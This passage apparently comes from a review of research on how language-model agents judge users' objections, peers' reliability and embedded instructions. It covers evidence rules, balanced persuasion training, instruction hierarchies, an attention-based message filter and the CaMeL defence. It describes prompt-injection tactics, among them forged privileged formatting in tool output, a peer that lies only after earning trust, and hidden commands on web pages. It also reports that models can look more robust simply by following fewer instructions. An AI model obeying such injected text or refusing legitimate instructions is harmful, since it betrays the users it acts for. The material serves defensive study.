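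| Plain disagreement | Warning | 86.7% | 95.8% | 0.61 | −1.41 |
| Plain disagreement | Evidence rule | 27.5% | 50.4% | 0.61 | +0.29 |
| Citation | None | 96.0% | 98.0% | – | – |
| Citation | Warning | 89.3% | 94.3% | 0.33 | −1.39 |
| Citation | Evidence rule | 70.0% | 96.5% | 1.25 | −1.14 |

When users claimed authority, the evidence rule made Llama much stricter but no better at telling who was right. It cut wrong concessions by 87 points and accepted valid corrections by 61, but Llama's d′, which measures how well it separates right objections from wrong ones, was no higher than with the short warning. Llama would still give more correct answers with the rule than with the warning if fewer than about 54% of the users who object are right.

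The exception is citations, where Llama rejected more of the wrong users with the evidence rule than with the warning, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. The wrong users had cited invented textbooks and the right users real ones, so the rule may have led Llama to check whether it recognized the book. It may also have led Llama to work through the problem again.

GPT-6 Luna already conceded to few wrong users, so the rule had little to improve. When users simply disagreed, the rule reduced the share of wrong users Luna conceded to from 4.0% to 2.3%, but it also reduced the share of valid corrections Luna accepted from 46.0% to 24.0%. On those figures, the rule would give Luna more correct answers only if fewer than about 7% of objecting users were right. With the rule, Ministral 3B conceded to 78% of wrong users who claimed authority, up from 62%, although the rule prohibited changing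 an answer for that reason.

The experiment was a harsh test of the evidence rule, because the simulated users never gave an argument, even when a model asked for one. A real user who was right could often have explained why. A fairer test would include users with sound and unsound arguments, and measure how well the rule helps a model tell them apart.

### Telling the agent what to look for

Pradhan and Goley tried three prompts in the workplace threads where an analyst reports impossible statistics. The first was an instruction to think critically about all the sources, and the second was an instruction to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist of the exact checks needed, such as whether a confidence interval was too narrow for the sample. They call the checklist deliberately unrealistic because whoever writes it has to know the flaw in advance.

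Their results for the checklist don't support their conclusion that all three prompts fail and that even the checklist produces "blanket skepticism". The next table gives the Source Preference Index, where 0 means the model followed the other sources and 1 means it followed the analyst.

| Model | Valid, no prompt | Impossible, no prompt | Valid, checklist | Impossible, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
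| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. It grew from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4, with hardly any loss of trust in valid figures. Pradhan and Goley set a stricter standard, under which a prompt succeeds only if trust in valid statistics doesn't fall at all. Sonnet's trust in valid statistics fell by 0.30, which shows why that standard matters, but the prompt still made Sonnet better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones. In the other three models, trust in valid statistics rose.

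Their conclusion better fits the results from the more realistic prompts. Asking for critical thinking had little effect on the gap. Asking the models to verify the statistics widened it from 0.01 to 0.20 in Opus, but changed it by at most 0.04 in the other five. The checklist may have worked because it supplied knowledge the models lacked or didn't think to use, such as the limit on how strongly two noisy measurements can correlate.

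Zhang and colleagues got a larger effect by telling models how to weigh evidence. They reused the scenarios in which two sources disagree, adding different kinds of text to the prompt but no new evidence. The figures show how much the models' choices changed, in percentage points, when the two sources' records were swapped.

| Text added to the prompt | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.6 |
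| Irrelevant text of matched length | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relevant facts restated | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Same facts, organised by source | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts and a weighting rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

General suspicion can't produce this result, because the model has to choose one of two claims and its score rises only if it chooses the source with the better record more often. Organising the facts made little difference, but the rule raised the score by 39 points in one model and 47 in the other. Both models still answered every question correctly when a trusted record settled the matter.

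The text also made the two models less sensitive to the order of the paragraphs. In Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of order fell from 41.8 points to 6.6 when the researchers restated the facts. Irrelevant text alone reduced it to 16.0, so attention to the evidence doesn't explain all of the improvement.

The smaller Qwen3.5-9B ignored the records whatever the prompt contained. The rule did make it give more weight to whether two reports came from separate observations. The effect of that difference grew from 36 to 58 points. One instruction can therefore improve different kinds of judgement in different models. Most scenarios have no correct answer, so the experiment shows that the 27-billion-parameter models used the records more, but it doesn't show that they were right more often.

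It is harder to tell whether drawing attention to motives makes models more discerning. Wu and colleagues added a sentence about the YouTube channel's intentions and incentives to their questions about sponsored videos. Agreement with the rational model rose significantly in eight of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Prompts about bias in general, or about the norms of conversation, worked less well.

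But every video in that experiment was a paid promotion, so there were no unpaid recommendations that a discerning model should have trusted more. The researchers also added the sentence to both their questions about the speaker and their question about the product, so the answers may have agreed better partly because they all reflected the same consideration.

### Training on good and bad messages together

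If every user in a training set is wrong, a model can get full marks by refusing everyone. If half of them are right, refusing everyone earns only half marks, and so does agreeing with everyone. To do better, the model has to find some difference between the users who are right and those who are wrong.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tested this on models that are now old. Training models only to resist persuasion destroyed their ability to accept correct answers, and training them only to accept it generally did the reverse. Training on a mixture of both gave the best overall accuracy on a test with equal numbers of good and bad persuasion attempts. In the two Llama models, the mixture did best on every measure, which suggests it did more than trade one kind of error for the other.

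Balanced training also helped models work in pairs. When Llama 3.1 70B discussed questions with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, the team's accuracy depended on which model spoke first. One-sided training didn't fix this and made the team less accurate, but after balanced training the pair did well in either order. A strong model has to accept some of its partner's arguments to learn from them, and resist others to keep its right answers.

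Zhou and colleagues trained models to use their peers' records, which the small models in their earlier tests had largely ignored. Their method, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task into two stages. The agent first sees only the previous rounds and writes a profile of each peer's reliability. It then receives the new question, the peers' answers and the profile it wrote, but not the earlier rounds. A persuasive answer can't influence the profile because the agent writes it before seeing the new answers.

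During training, the agent can earn one reward for naming the most reliable peer in the first stage and another for a correct final answer. The table shows Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy after different kinds of training.

| Task | Peers show | One stage | Two stages | Two stages, with reward for naming the peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Answers | 73.0% | 75.7% | 81.1% |
| Mathematics | Reasoning too | 86.5% | 94.6% | 100% |
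| Coding | Answers | 75.7% | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| Coding | Reasoning too | 86.5% | 91.9% | 100% |

The separation matters, because accuracy in mathematics with answers only fell from 73.0% to 62.2% when the researchers used the same extra reward without splitting the task. The model had learned to guess the reliable peer from clues in the current round, which earned the reward but taught it little about the record.

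These results again come from groups in which one of two peers is always right. Zhou and colleagues also tested groups with four peers on harder questions. On a set of science questions, Qwen 3 4B scored 55.0% alone, 42.5% when it saw its peers' answers without their history, and 70.0% with the new method. The set had only 40 questions, so the model answered 28 correctly with the method and 22 alone. In a version where three peers argued for wrong answers, Qwen 3 8B scored 50.0% with the method and 52.5% without any peers.

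An agent that has learned to rely on its peers' past records is also easier for a trusted peer to mislead. When the researchers made the reliable peer give a wrong answer, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, which used the two stages without special training, fell by more than 40%. Some of that drop is reasonable, because a peer with a perfect record deserves trust. But an attacker could answer honestly for a while and then lie, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a trusted peer may later fail or be compromised. An agent would need to keep checking the content of its peers' messages to notice such a change.

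### Training models to rank instructions

Agents need a different kind of training to handle commands, because they have to learn who may give them. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed training models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), they trained GPT-3.5 to do this with invented conflicts and three levels of privilege. The 2026 paper extends the idea to five levels and penalises a model more for more serious violations, such as letting tool output override the platform's safety rules.

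Guo and colleagues at OpenAI made GPT-5-Mini more robust with the training described earlier. But a model can also score better by following fewer instructions of any kind, as Llama 2 did when Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned it. For others to detect this, developers would need to publish how often a trained model follows embedded instructions that the user has authorised.

Training a model to follow role tags more closely also makes wrong tags more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that this training gives privileged text more influence, including text wrongly tagged as privileged. Attackers have already forged the formatting of privileged messages inside tool output. The software around a model therefore has to label text correctly, or the training will help attackers.

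### Reading a model's attention

A system can inspect messages before an agent acts on them, instead of changing how the agent responds. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, built a filter called A-Trust that uses a model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the text influences the next step. The filter feeds the message to Llama 3.1 8B and records how strongly each of the model's 32 attention heads focuses on it, averaged across layers, rather than asking the model to judge the message.

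From these 32 numbers, six simple classifiers estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The filter blocks a message if any of the six scores passes its threshold. Let D be the share of bad messages that a classifier flags and A the share of good ones it flags by mistake. He and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises:

D + (1 − A) − A − (1 − D) = 2(D − A)

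A filter that flags everything scores zero, and so does one that flags nothing. The threshold therefore rewards discrimination, not suspicion.

In groups of agents under four kinds of attack, the filter caught 77 to 90% of the malicious messages. It wrongly flagged about 7 to 10% of messages in tasks the group had solved correctly without an attack. For comparison, He and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each message. On mathematics problems with the agents in a chain, the two methods had almost the same false-alarm rate (7.3% for the filter and 7.5% for GPT-4o), but against one attack the filter caught 84.1% of malicious messages and GPT-4o caught 62.9%. Counting a flagged malicious message as a hit, d′ was 2.45 for the filter and 1.77 for GPT-4o.

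He et al. interpret this as a mismatch between what a model detects internally and what it outputs. The comparison can't establish that, because the attention data came from Llama and the ratings from GPT-4o. When its factual score was uncertain, the filter also used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could search the web, so part of the filter's success may come from looking things up.

False alarms reduce accuracy when there is no attack. The paper's text puts this loss at under 2%, but its results show errors rising by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points, and by more than 2 points in half of the twelve settings. The filter's value therefore depends on how common attacks are. In one setting, four fully connected agents write code while an attacker inserts errors into their messages. The filter lowers the error rate from 48.9% to 38.6% under attack, but raises it from 28.7% to 32.8% when there is no attack,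 so it reduces total errors only if the attacker targets more than about 28% of tasks. For mathematics problems in the same arrangement, the threshold is about 3%.

The system makes fewer mistakes when it judges agents by their record instead of judging each message separately. It removes an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries look untrustworthy. In the experiments, this rule caught every malicious agent and removed no honest ones. An honest agent whose messages are wrongly flagged 10% of the time would almost never reach 80%. But the rule is worse at catching attackers that lie only occasionally, since one that lies in one message out of five would also stay below the limit.

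Most of the filter's six criteria also have little to do with truth. The supplier's false certificate could be relevant, consistent and well written, while an engineer's clumsy note correcting the pressure rating might fail on clarity. The filter would have to catch the certificate through its factual score, and the surest check is still to ask the body that supposedly issued it.

### Settling authority outside the model

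All of these remedies still rely on a model's judgement, which an attacker can try to fool. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that uses ordinary software to control what the agent can do. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A separate reading model extracts information from pages and e-mails but can't use tools. The software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks fixed security rules before every action. In the valve example, the hidden command can't add an e-mail step to the program, because the planning model never reads the page. A rule can also stop the agent from sending the price list to an address that came from the supplier. These guarantees hold only if the rules are right, and the design has trouble with requests such as "follow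 the set-up steps on this page", where the plan depends on untrusted text. It also doesn't stop the agent from acting on false information. If the buyer asks the agent to order the valves only if they have a safety certificate, the supplier's page can falsely claim that they do. The reading model reports the claim, the software correctly records that it came from the supplier's page, and the agent places an authorised order for uncertified valves.
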